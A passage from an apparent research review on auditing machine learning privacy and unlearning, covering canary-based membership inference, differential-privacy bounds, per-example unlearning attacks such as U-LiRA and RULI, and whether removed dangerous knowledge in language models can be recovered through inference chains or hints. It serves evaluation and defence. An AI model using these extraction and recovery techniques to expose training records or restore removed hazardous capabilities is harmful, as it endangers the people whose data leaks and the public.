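SELENA was harder. It trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data, and its final model learns about each picture only from teachers that did not train on that picture. SELENA's designers proved that the teachers' answers about a picture reveal nothing about whether it was in the data, but the proof ignores near-duplicates. A teacher that trained on a mislabelled picture tends to give a near-duplicate the same wrong label, and the final model learns the mistake from that teacher. The default canaries, which were mislabelled but had no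 added duplicates, had a TPR of 13.8%. When Aerni and colleagues gave each one a correctly labelled duplicate, the TPR rose to 52.7%, roughly the most they could expect, since the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. Without the duplicates, an auditor would have underestimated the leak by a factor of almost four.

DP-SGD did best at comparable accuracy, with the medium version leaking about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the other defences. But when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, its canary TPR rose to 63.2%, which is worse than SELENA's at a higher accuracy. They suspect that no defence can protect outliers in this accuracy range, because a model may have to memorise rare pictures to classify other rare pictures correctly. These results all come from one collection of small images, so they show that the ranking of defences can change but provide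 little evidence of how often it does.

### Differential privacy, a bound for every record

The guarantee behind DP-SGD contains no average over records. As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, define it, a randomised algorithm *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one person's data, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

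P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε is small, adding or removing one person hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term δ is a small allowance for rare failures, often around 0.00001. The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets, so it covers the most unusual record as well as the typical one.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to flag a given record. The probability on the left is then the TPR for that record, the one on the right is the FPR, and the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Leaving out the tiny δ and rearranging gives

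ε ≥ ln(TPR ÷ FPR)

A mathematical proof about the training algorithm sets an upper limit on ε, and a successful attack sets a lower one. Auditors use this to check the proofs. If the attack's lower limit is above the proof's upper limit, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. At an FPR of 0.1%, the figures given so far imply these lower limits:

| Attack results | TPR | Implied lower limit on ε |
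|---|---|---|
| Most exposed CIFAR-10 picture | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| All CIFAR-10 pictures, pooled | 4% | 3.7 |
| Name and shame, pooled over 50,000 records | 0.102% | 0.02 |

The true ε of name and shame is infinite because it always outputs 1 when the target is present and never does when the target is absent. The pooled estimate of 0.02 is a valid but useless lower limit.

The 6.9 is uncertain because only about 10,000 of the attacked models had not trained on the picture, so its FPR of 0.1% is based on about ten false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.18%, which reduces the lower bound on ε to about 6.3. The picture is also the worst of 50,000, which may be partly due to chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of pictures, reduces the bound to about 5.6, still well above the pooled estimate.

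DP-SGD's formal guarantee does not explain its good results above. At an FPR of 0.1%, any ε above 6.9 allows a TPR of 100%, and the guaranteed ε was over 3,000 for the medium version and over 100 million for the high-accuracy one. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend DP-SGD at these settings only for its good measured performance against known attacks.

### Auditing with a single training run

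An audit of one record requires many training runs, because one correct guess about its membership could be luck. Kamath (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Outstanding Paper*, recalls a case in which researchers trained 250,000 small models and exposed an error in a published privacy proof. They needed only about 1,000, but even one extra run is too expensive for a large model. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit with a single run, which can be the one that produces the final model:

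1. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores each canary, for example by the model's loss on it, guesses "in" for the best-predicted canaries and "out" for the worst-predicted, and abstains on the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and works out which values of ε they rule out.

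The last step works because, when δ is zero, differential privacy limits the probability that any guess is correct to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is 98.2% for ε = 4. If the auditor gets more guesses right than that rate could plausibly produce by chance, ε must be higher than 4.

The method takes little compute, but the lower limits it gives on ε tend to be loose. Even an auditor who gets 100 out of 100 guesses right can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 3.5. Showing that ε is at least 6.9 would take about 3,000 correct guesses without a mistake. On a CIFAR-10 model with a guaranteed ε of 4, Steinke and colleagues reached a lower limit of 1.8, assuming an auditor who could watch every training step and insert artificial signals into it.

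Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show that part of this gap would remain even with the best possible canaries and guesses. One of their examples is a variant of name and shame, an algorithm that publishes a randomly chosen record. A single run tells the auditor about that record for certain and nothing about the others. One correct guess isn't enough to prove a leak, and as the auditor guesses about more records, the accuracy falls towards 50%, as if the algorithm leaked nothing. They conclude that one-run auditing measures a weaker form of privacy that "only protects the average element from the typical output". A worst-case test that needs only one run therefore still relies on an average, though over records the auditor has chosen for their exposure.

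Audits often compute confidence intervals by resampling the canaries. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for such audits, points out that this method assumes the canaries are independent. That assumption fails when the canaries share a training run.

Some researchers now compute canaries instead of choosing them by hand. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts every pixel of a canary to make it as easy to detect as possible. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tested these canaries and a newer type on CIFAR-10. Both gave clearly higher limits than mislabelled pictures when the guaranteed ε was 10. At a guaranteed ε of 1, every type gave a limit near zero, and the limits varied widely from run to run.

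### Canaries in language models

Developers of large language models have for years tested for memorisation with canaries, typically strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and have reported that their models memorise little. Other researchers have extracted plenty of training data from such models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute the discrepancy to the choice of data. Extraction finds whatever the model memorised best, whereas random canaries are not especially memorable.

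Their own canaries consist of ordinary text followed by a one-token secret. In the most effective version, the secret is a new token that occurs nowhere else in the training data. When they fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simple loss threshold detected 49.6% of these canaries at an FPR of 1%, but only 4.2% of those with a random token as the secret. In one-run audits of a GPT-2 model with a guaranteed ε of 4, the average lower bound on ε was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. An auditor using random canaries would have found practically no leak. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the random canaries were detected more often, at 44.2% compared with 28.2% for new tokens.

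The best canary also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write canary emails at various "temperatures", where higher temperatures make unlikely words more common. They mixed these into a public archive of Enron emails and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on the result. The strangest emails, from high temperatures, were the easiest to recognise as training data. Emails from moderate temperatures were more exposed to reconstruction, in which the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens and the model must produce the next ten. *The Canary's Echo* reports that canaries built for attacks on the model itself are a poor choice when a developer releases only synthetic text written by the model. Mitchell and colleagues call a good audit result a necessary but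 often insufficient condition for privacy.

All of these audits require someone to insert canaries before training, which rules out most outside auditors. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid this requirement by using fixed-format random strings that are already in the training data. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as non-members, without retraining the model.

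Even a correct finding about a single record's membership may not answer the auditor's question. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times, and tried to make four small models reproduce them. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies, it reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after 50.

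The same study also tested whether membership scores could predict which of the secrets the models would reproduce. The best predictor, the model's loss, had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. A recent membership attack reached only 0.54, although in a separate audit it had distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 on several models. An auditor who ranked the secrets by this score and inspected only the top of the list would have missed many that an attacker could extract.

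The four models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 5 reproduced none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, but the training also made them less capable. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

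## What happens when unlearning is tested one example at a time?

Unlearning changes the task of a membership inference attack. The tester has to distinguish a record that was trained on and then unlearned from one that was never used in training. If the unlearning were perfect, both histories would lead to the same distribution of models, and no attack could do better than guessing.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted the coin-toss test from ordinary membership inference to unlearning. On heads, the attacker gets an example from the forget set. The attacker also has the unlearned model and knows how the developer trained and unlearned it. Earlier unlearning papers had mostly used population attacks, which apply one decision rule to every example. A weak attack can fail even when the unlearning is poor, and Hayes and colleagues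 suspected that this had happened often. They therefore adapted LiRA into a per-example attack, which uses a separate rule for each example.

### How opposite errors cancel out

To see what a single rule can miss, suppose a method unlearns two pictures. φ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, converted as in LiRA, and every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Mean φ if never seen | Mean φ after unlearning |
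|---|---|---|
| Hard picture | 1 | 3 |
| Easy picture | 3 | 1 |

The model still retains too much information about the hard picture. It now does worse on the easy picture than if it had never seen it, which Hayes and colleagues call over-unlearning. Pooled over the two pictures, the forgotten scores and the unseen scores have exactly the same distribution, so a population attack on them is right 50% of the time. An attacker who sets a threshold of 2 for each picture, and knows which side of it the forgotten scores mostly fall on, is right 84% of the time on each.

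### U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues named their attack U-LiRA. For one target example, it works as follows:

1. The attacker draws a dataset that includes the example, trains a shadow model on it and applies the unlearning method to the example.
2. The attacker trains another model on the same dataset without the example.
3. The attacker repeats the first two steps many times with new datasets and, as in LiRA, fits one Gaussian to the "forgotten" scores and another to the "never seen" scores.
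4. The attacker computes φ on the model under test and divides the height of the "forgotten" curve at that point by the sum of both heights. The result is a predicted membership probability. Above one half, the attacker says that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it.

Doing this separately for thousands of examples would take too much computation, so Hayes and colleagues shared the models between examples. They trained 256 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-18, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They then unlearned 40 different forget sets from each classifier, starting from the original each time, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Every forget set held 200 random pictures from the same class, which earlier work had found especially hard to unlearn. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models and the other half as targets.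 Each of the class's 5,000 pictures had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

For comparison, the team used the strongest population attack they could find. It trains a simple classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forgotten and half of the unseen pictures, then tests it on the rest. This gives the attack an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from shadow models.

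Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning reduced this the most. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from the original model's outputs on the forget set and match them on the retain set. ℓ1-sparse unlearning continues training on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many parameters towards zero. Against both methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's. If the population attack scored 54%, for instance, U-LiRA would have scored between 58% and 62%.

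That number is modest for a paper that warns of a false sense of privacy. It is also an average, which is the fault that Carlini and colleagues had found in accuracy three years earlier. U-LiRA makes a separate decision for each picture, but the main result is the share of correct decisions across all pictures and 5,120 target models. Hayes and colleagues did not report a TPR at a low FPR.

The classifiers were also easy to attack. They got only 73% of new pictures right because they were trained on half the usual data and without altered copies of the pictures. Training without such copies makes LiRA-style attacks stronger. The results show that the population attack missed a leak, but not how large the leak would be in a carefully trained model.

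### Examples that become more exposed

For each of the 5,000 pictures, Hayes and colleagues took 100 target models that had unlearned it and compared the predicted membership probability (the probability that the picture was in the training data) before and after unlearning. With most methods, the probability fell for a large share of the pictures. But every method also made some pictures easier to identify as training data than before. Someone who asks a developer to delete a photograph could end up more exposed because of the request.

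Unlearning can also affect people who made no deletion request. When the team repeated the comparison for pictures in the retain set, exposure rose for more than half of them under SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning. It rose for nearly 70% under NegGrad+, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. That continued training is a likely cause, since extra passes over the same pictures make the model more likely to memorise them. The 70% figure counts every increase, however small, so it doesn't show how serious the harm is.

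Later studies found the same kind of effect but did not confirm its size. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that LiRA and two other attacks did only slightly better on retained data after unlearning than before. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) measured the ratio of TPR to FPR for each example and found that a small fraction of both forgotten and retained examples became riskier. The effect also depends on the unlearning method. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues found that SFTC strengthened the membership signal of retained data, while simply training the model to do badly on the forget set often weakened the signal for both forgotten and retained data.

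### Why a good stopping point for the average fails single examples

Hayes and colleagues also tried U-LiRA on PaLM 2, a large language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 written for the test: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information (such as someone's salary) and 100 false or adversarial answers. The model memorised all 300. They then unlearned one group at a time with two simple methods and ran the attack after each pass through the data. Training shadow models was feasible only because the fine-tuning set was so small, and each Gaussian was still estimated from just ten models.

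For the personal information and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. But when the team unlearned the random strings by further training on the retained data, the "forgotten" and "never seen" scores overlapped heavily after two passes, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. It rose again from the third pass, and by the tenth it was back at its level before unlearning. By then, the model assigned the forgotten strings a lower probability than strings it had never seen, which made them just as easy to identify.

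The right moment to stop unlearning therefore differs from example to example, but an unlearning method normally stops once for the whole forget set. SCRUB stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar pictures that it never trained on. This rule is sensible for the average, but by then the model may still partly remember some examples and have already over-unlearned others, as in the invented case above.

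The obvious remedy is to decide separately for each example when to stop unlearning it. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings. They first measured how probable each string was to models that had never seen it, then stopped unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to that level. They ended the process when more than half of the strings had reached this point. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Because the examples share a model, unlearning one also affects others. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after the team had stopped unlearning them, probably because the model was learning to assign low probabilities to all random strings.

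Chance also affects the result for a single example. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the average predicted membership probability across 100 models that had unlearned it was above 0.9. Yet for ten of those models, U-LiRA wrongly classified the picture as never having been in the training data. The models differed only in the order of the pictures during training and unlearning. An auditor who tested one of those ten would have declared the picture forgotten.

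### Aiming at vulnerable examples

U-LiRA's test pictures were a random selection from one class, and most random pictures are hard to identify even without unlearning. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore chose their targets deliberately. Their framework, RULI, first runs an ordinary LiRA attack to find the most exposed ("vulnerable") and least exposed ("protected") training examples. The tester then mixes vulnerable examples with others in the forget set, as canaries, and measures the attack's success only on the canaries.

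The results depended on which examples accompanied the canaries. This table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10 for SCRUB and for GA+, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set and then repairs it with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Forgotten pictures | Attacked pictures | SCRUB | GA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3% | 7% |
| Random, from one class | The same | 1% | 3% |
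| Vulnerable only | Vulnerable | 5% | 6% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Vulnerable | 8.5% | 22.8% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Protected | 0% | 0% |

GA+ leaked almost four times as much about vulnerable pictures when it had to forget protected ones at the same time as when it forgot vulnerable ones alone. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this happens because GA+ averages its update over a whole batch, and in a mixed batch the update is too weak for the pictures that the model memorised most. Real deletion requests would presumably be mixed too. However, NegGrad+ leaked slightly more when it forgot only vulnerable pictures (21% against 18.5%). Each figure comes from a single run.

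Average accuracy did not reveal the difference between the two methods. On the mixed forget set, SCRUB's accuracy differed from a retrained model's by 7.5 points and GA+'s by 7.75.

RULI's best-known results are for methods based on gradient ascent, which train the model to do badly on the forget set. The TPR at 1% FPR was at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reached 54% on unlearned seven-word fragments ("7-grams") that small language models had memorised from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The language test had 250 forgotten and 250 unseen fragments, so an attacker with a 54% TPR identifies about 135 forgotten fragments while raising at most two false alarms. With so few unseen fragments, though, the true FPR could be nearly 3%.

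The choice of targets explains more of this than the new attack does. Over ten runs against SCRUB, the team's own version of U-LiRA had a true positive rate of 1.1% on random pictures from one class and 8.6% on vulnerable pictures in a mixed forget set. RULI's attack had rates of 1.7% and 11.8%, respectively. Changing the targets raised the rate by a factor of seven or eight, compared with about 1.5 for changing the attack.

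### Private, but not like a retrained model

Naderloui and colleagues also separated two questions that the unlearning game tends to treat as one. Their privacy test uses models that have been through an unlearning procedure, and compares examples the model trained on and unlearned with examples it never saw. Their "efficacy" test compares an unlearned model's output on a forgotten example with a retrained baseline's output. The results can differ because unlearning changes how a model treats all pictures, including ones that were never in its training data.

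The privacy attack on ℓ1-sparse unlearning was right only 54.4% of the time, so the method hid quite well which pictures had been forgotten. But it did not produce the model that retraining would have, since the efficacy test could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one with 81.1% accuracy.

U-LiRA as written uses retrained models for the "never seen" curve, so it mixes the two questions. In the published CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the models behind that curve had also unlearned something other than the picture being tested. The objection therefore applies more to the written procedure than to the published results.

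Another weakness is that U-LiRA models scores with Gaussians, but unlearning can leave scores in a lopsided or two-humped distribution that a bell curve fits badly. For one forgotten picture, Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time with Gaussians and 55.6% with a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram that doesn't assume a particular shape. RULI uses a kernel density estimate.

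Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones also revealed damage to the retain set. On CIFAR-10, the four unlearned models correctly classified between 45% and 81% of the most vulnerable retained pictures, compared with 96% for a retrained model. These are unusual pictures that a model gets right only by memorising them, and unlearning had made the models forget many of them. The loss barely affected average accuracy, which was still between 94% and 98% across all retained pictures.

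### How later methods do

The 2024 results cover methods from 2023 and earlier. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) reports U-LiRA results for six methods, some of them newer, on all forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures and on the 1% that the model had memorised most. An attacker who guesses would score 1% on either set.

| Method | TPR at 1% FPR, all forgotten pictures | TPR at 1% FPR, most memorised 1% |
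|---|---|---|
| SFRon | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| PGU | 4.0% | 51.1% |
| SCRUB | 4.7% | 22.7% |
| SalUn | 6.2% | 32.1% |
| Bad Teacher | 17.7% | 29.5% |

PGU scores better than SCRUB over all forgotten pictures but is the worst of the six on the most memorised ones. Maheri and colleagues propose an add-on that shifts a model's parameters to remove more of the trace of the forgotten data, almost without changing its predictions on retained data. With the add-on, the figure in the last column fell to 8.2% for NegGrad+ and 11.9% for SCRUB, but only to 43.1% for PGU.

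SFRon comes close to passing, at least against an attacker who can only query the model. U-LiRA reached an AUC of 0.51 against it, but a different attack that uses the parameters from before and after unlearning reached 0.67.

A method can also match the usual averages almost perfectly and still fail. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts forgotten pictures into two groups, those the model was confident about and those near the boundary between classes, and gives each group its own target. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model got 82.25% of forgotten pictures and 82.08% of new ones right, a smaller gap than a retrained model's. The U-LiRA attack still had an AUC of 0.749, the best result among the methods compared, so two groups are evidently too few.

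The best results so far come from setting a target for every picture. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with an add-on called SALA, which first estimates what φ should be for each picture if the model had never seen it, and how much that value varies between training runs. During unlearning, a penalty pulls φ for each forgotten picture towards its own target, and φ for each retained picture towards the value expected of a training picture. Unlearning stops when at least 95% of the pictures are within two standard deviations of their targets. SALA is in effect the remedy that Hayes and colleagues tried without success, except that it also pulls φ back if the unlearning has gone too far.

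On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues compared it with 12 existing methods, five of which appear below. The closeness score combines the gaps in average accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, and a score of 1 means no gap. Both attacks use a separate rule for each example. The ordinary attack looks for signs that a picture is in the training data, while RULI looks for signs that the model has unlearned it.

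| Method | Average closeness to retraining | Accuracy of ordinary attack | Accuracy of RULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.95 | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| RUM | 0.94 | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| SFRon | 0.87 | 54.2% | 76.8% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.86 | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| SalUn with SALA | 0.97 | 52.4% | 52.2% |

The unlearning method SalUn comes close to retraining on average and withstands the ordinary attack, but RULI, an attack that tests one example at a time, identifies the forgotten pictures 92% of the time. The model's outputs on those pictures resemble neither those on training data nor those on unseen data. Adding SALA to SalUn reduces RULI's accuracy from 92% to 52%, and from 92.3% to 52.4% on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

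Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA and the population attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order, and suggested that an attack that needs little compute might be enough to tell which of two methods is better. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this as a reason to use only simple attacks. But of the 12 methods that Xiao and colleagues tested, the three that did best against the ordinary attack were among the four that did worst against RULI. Together with PGU's fall from third place to last, this suggests that the agreement found in 2024 depended on the methods tested then. Other studies keep the strong attack but use fewer shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA accuracies between 68% and 98% for the removal of a whole class, using three unlearned shadow models where Hayes and colleagues used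 128 per picture.

The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Attacks on SFRon performed near chance in Maheri and colleagues' test, which unlearned about 1% of the training data, but the RULI attack was correct 77% of the time in Xiao and colleagues' test, which unlearned 20%. The tests also used different attacks and settings, so neither figure represents SFRon in general.

SALA's 52% is again an average accuracy, without a TPR at a low FPR or a separate result for the most exposed pictures. Its stopping rule allows 5% of the pictures to miss their targets, or 500 in a forget set of 10,000. Some would miss by chance even if the unlearning were perfect, but the rule does not check whether the same ones miss every time. SALA also adjusts the same score that the attack measures, so an attacker who used other outputs might do better. The targets come from shadow models that take 32 times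 as much computation as an ordinary training run on CIFAR-10. Estimating the targets with only one run raises RULI's accuracy to 56%.

The evidence for language models is thinner and mixed. When Xiao and colleagues unlearned passages of WikiText-103 from GPT-2, RULI's accuracy was only 52% to 58% even without SALA, so there was little leakage to remove. Naderloui and colleagues found their 54% TPR on fragments they had deliberately made small models memorise, and they doubt that per-example attacks are practical for production-scale language models. All of these experiments, including the one on PaLM 2, tested text that the researchers had added in their own training runs. To take away a dangerous capability, a developer must remove knowledge that a large model picked up from many documents in its original training, and none of the experiments tested that.

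## Does an argument about private records apply to dangerous knowledge?

An audit of dangerous knowledge looks much like a membership inference test once each term has a counterpart:

| Membership inference | Capability removal audit |
|---|---|
| An example (one training record) | An item (one fact, question or task) |
| A member of the training data | An item the model still knows |
| A non-member | An item the model does not know |
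| A true positive: the attack flags a member | The audit finds a surviving item |
| A false positive: the attack flags a non-member | The auditor mistakes a guess for knowledge |

The argument applies imperfectly to dangerous knowledge. Privacy researchers decide by coin toss which examples go into the training data, so they can count exactly how often an attack guesses wrong. Nobody has such a record of the dangerous knowledge left in a model, so the auditor has to infer it from the model's answers, some of which are right by chance. Nor can anyone list every dangerous fact the way a hospital can list its patients. The auditor therefore tests a sample, and an item outside it may be far more exposed than any item in it.

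### A misuser chooses the questions

An average over items describes what happens when someone asks about an item at random, but a misuser asks for the item they need. If several items would do, they can try each one with little effort and keep what works. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how little a misuser might need, with an imagined user who knows everything required to make a toxic molecule except the details of one chemical reaction. Those details are innocuous on their own, but a model that supplies them completes the recipe. How safe the model is on every other item makes no difference to this user, just as it makes no difference to a patient whose record leaks.

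However, a misuser has to recognise the right answer. If a model answers ten questions confidently and gets two right, a user without expertise may not know which two to trust. Someone attacking software can often run the code to see whether it works, but testing a biological or chemical procedure takes a laboratory. Knowledge that survives removal is therefore most useful to a misuser when it is easy to check.

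### One item or ten steps

Suppose a developer tries to remove 1,000 facts, any one of which is enough to let someone do serious harm. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of surviving, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 23,000. Even if each fact's chance of surviving is 0.07%, the chance that none survives is only about one half.

Now suppose that the harm takes ten steps, the user knows none of them, and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving. The survival rate is ten times as high as before, but the chance that all ten steps survive is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. An auditor would have little reason to worry about any single surviving step.

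This reassuring result assumes that each step survives filtering independently, which is doubtful. One document often describes several steps of the same process, so a filter that misses the document misses all of those steps. The next table keeps the average survival rate at 10% and changes only how survival is distributed over 100 such chains.

| How steps survive | Chance that a given chain survives whole | Expected whole chains out of 100 |
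|---|---|---|
| Independently, each at 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000001 |
| At 95% in one chain out of 20, at 5.5% in the rest | 3% | 3 |
| All together or not at all | 10% | 10 |

The average is the same in every row, so it can't tell the auditor which row applies.

A chain can't be more likely to survive than its least likely step, however the steps are correlated. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, rating a chain of facts by the model's lowest confidence in any one fact. So a developer who completely removes one essential step has broken the chain, even if the other nine survive. Within a chain, the most thoroughly removed step matters most, which is the opposite of the privacy case.

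That holds only if the step has no substitute. If each of the ten steps has ten interchangeable methods, and each method has an independent 10% chance of surviving, then each step has about a 65% chance of keeping at least one method. The chance of a complete route is then about 1.4%, over a hundred million times higher than with one method per step.

### Resembling a retrained model is not the same as being unable to answer

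Privacy researchers want an unlearned model to behave like one that never saw the data. For dangerous knowledge, the developer wants a model that can't give the answer. The two standards can disagree:

| What the unlearned model does on an item | Privacy standard | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| It can't answer, and neither can a retrained model | Pass | Pass |
| It works out the answer, as a retrained model would | Pass | Fail |
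| It does conspicuously worse than a retrained model | Fail | Pass |
| It answers, although a retrained model can't | Fail | Fail |

The third row limits what the per-example unlearning experiments can contribute here. An attack may recognise forgotten pictures only because the unlearning went too far. This is still a privacy failure, because it reveals that a person's photograph was in the training data. Removing too much knowledge about nerve agents doesn't create a similar danger, because it only makes the model unusually bad at answering questions about them.

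The second row creates the opposite problem, because even perfect retraining might not be enough. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data are the safety counterpart of a retrained baseline, but text that passes a filter can still contain clues to the removed knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, and use this to answer other questions. The experiment shows that such inference is possible, but its hints were deliberate and plentiful, so it doesn't show how often ordinary text allows it.

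### Deducing a fact from what remains

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turned this worry into a stricter standard. Unlearning a fact is "deep", rather than superficial, only if the fact cannot be deduced, by a given set of rules, from other facts that the model retains.

Real inferences are often less certain than rules allow, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a judge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They chose 200 facts that each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters knew, and applied five unlearning methods. They searched the unlearned model for chains of up to three related facts that led to the target fact. The judge, a stronger model, read these chains and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from them. The score is the average relative fall in this rating, so 1 means the judge can no longer infer anything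 and 0 means no change.

In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge had the related facts than when it had only the target fact. In more than half, it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because the original scores were close to zero. But a high score could also fall sharply. When SCRUB was used to update all of Llama-3-8B's parameters, its score was 0.96 with only the target fact and 0.66 with the related facts.

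In one case, a model had become uncertain that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still retained the facts that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two. The inference is more a good guess than a deduction, since a company can own buildings by other architects, but a good guess may be enough for an attacker. Because the judge did the reasoning, the result shows what someone could work out with the model's help, not what the model would say when asked.

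An obvious remedy is to remove the supporting facts too. Wang and colleagues tried this on larger models with 100 facts about Harry Potter, chosen because many chains of other facts support them. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley have the same parents, so it follows that they are siblings. The table gives results for NPO, a method that trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability than the original model did. A chain score of 1 means that every supporting chain is broken. The "minimum cut" is the set of facts whose removal breaks every chain the researchers found while losing the least other knowledge.

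| Facts removed | Chain score, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Chain score, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.79 | 89% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 65% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% |

The perfect 1.00 came from a model so damaged that it scored zero on a test of general reasoning. The minimum cut avoids most of that damage, but its chain score is an average over chains, and one intact chain is enough to recover a fact. Qwen had about 32 supporting chains per target, so a target with 30 broken chains and two intact ones would score 0.94.

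The first row also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Wang and colleagues updated all of Qwen's parameters, removing only the targets disrupted most of its supporting chains. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the score was at most 0.11 for all five methods and negative for three, where a negative score means that the chains became stronger.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested the reverse direction, in which the forgotten fact is an unstated step in answering a longer question. If a model should have forgotten that a man was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. They wrote questions with six logical structures and measured how far unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on each. For one method on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 59% on direct questions and 63.5% on simple chains,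 but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Another method made the model 55% more accurate on questions that apply a general rule to a case. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy more on simple chains than on direct questions, so indirect questions are not always the harder test, and an auditor can't know in advance which form will reveal the most.

They also tried to recover the facts that unlearning had hidden, using three techniques that gave the model no new information, such as repeating the key words of the question. They tested each technique on three models and six unlearning methods. In 40 of these 54 combinations, the recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones, though many of the differences are only a few points.

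### Can a model reinvent what it has lost?

All of these experiments concern facts, most of them about people, places and fictional characters. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed methods, which are closer to a dangerous capability. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 famous algorithms, one at a time. They then gave each model a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only by using the missing algorithm or something as fast. The model could run code, submit solutions and revise them after a failure. It had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels.

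Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20. One model reconstructed the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, which is used in data compression, in every attempt with detailed hints and in none without them. Someone who wants to misuse a model and already has an outline of a procedure could supply similar hints.

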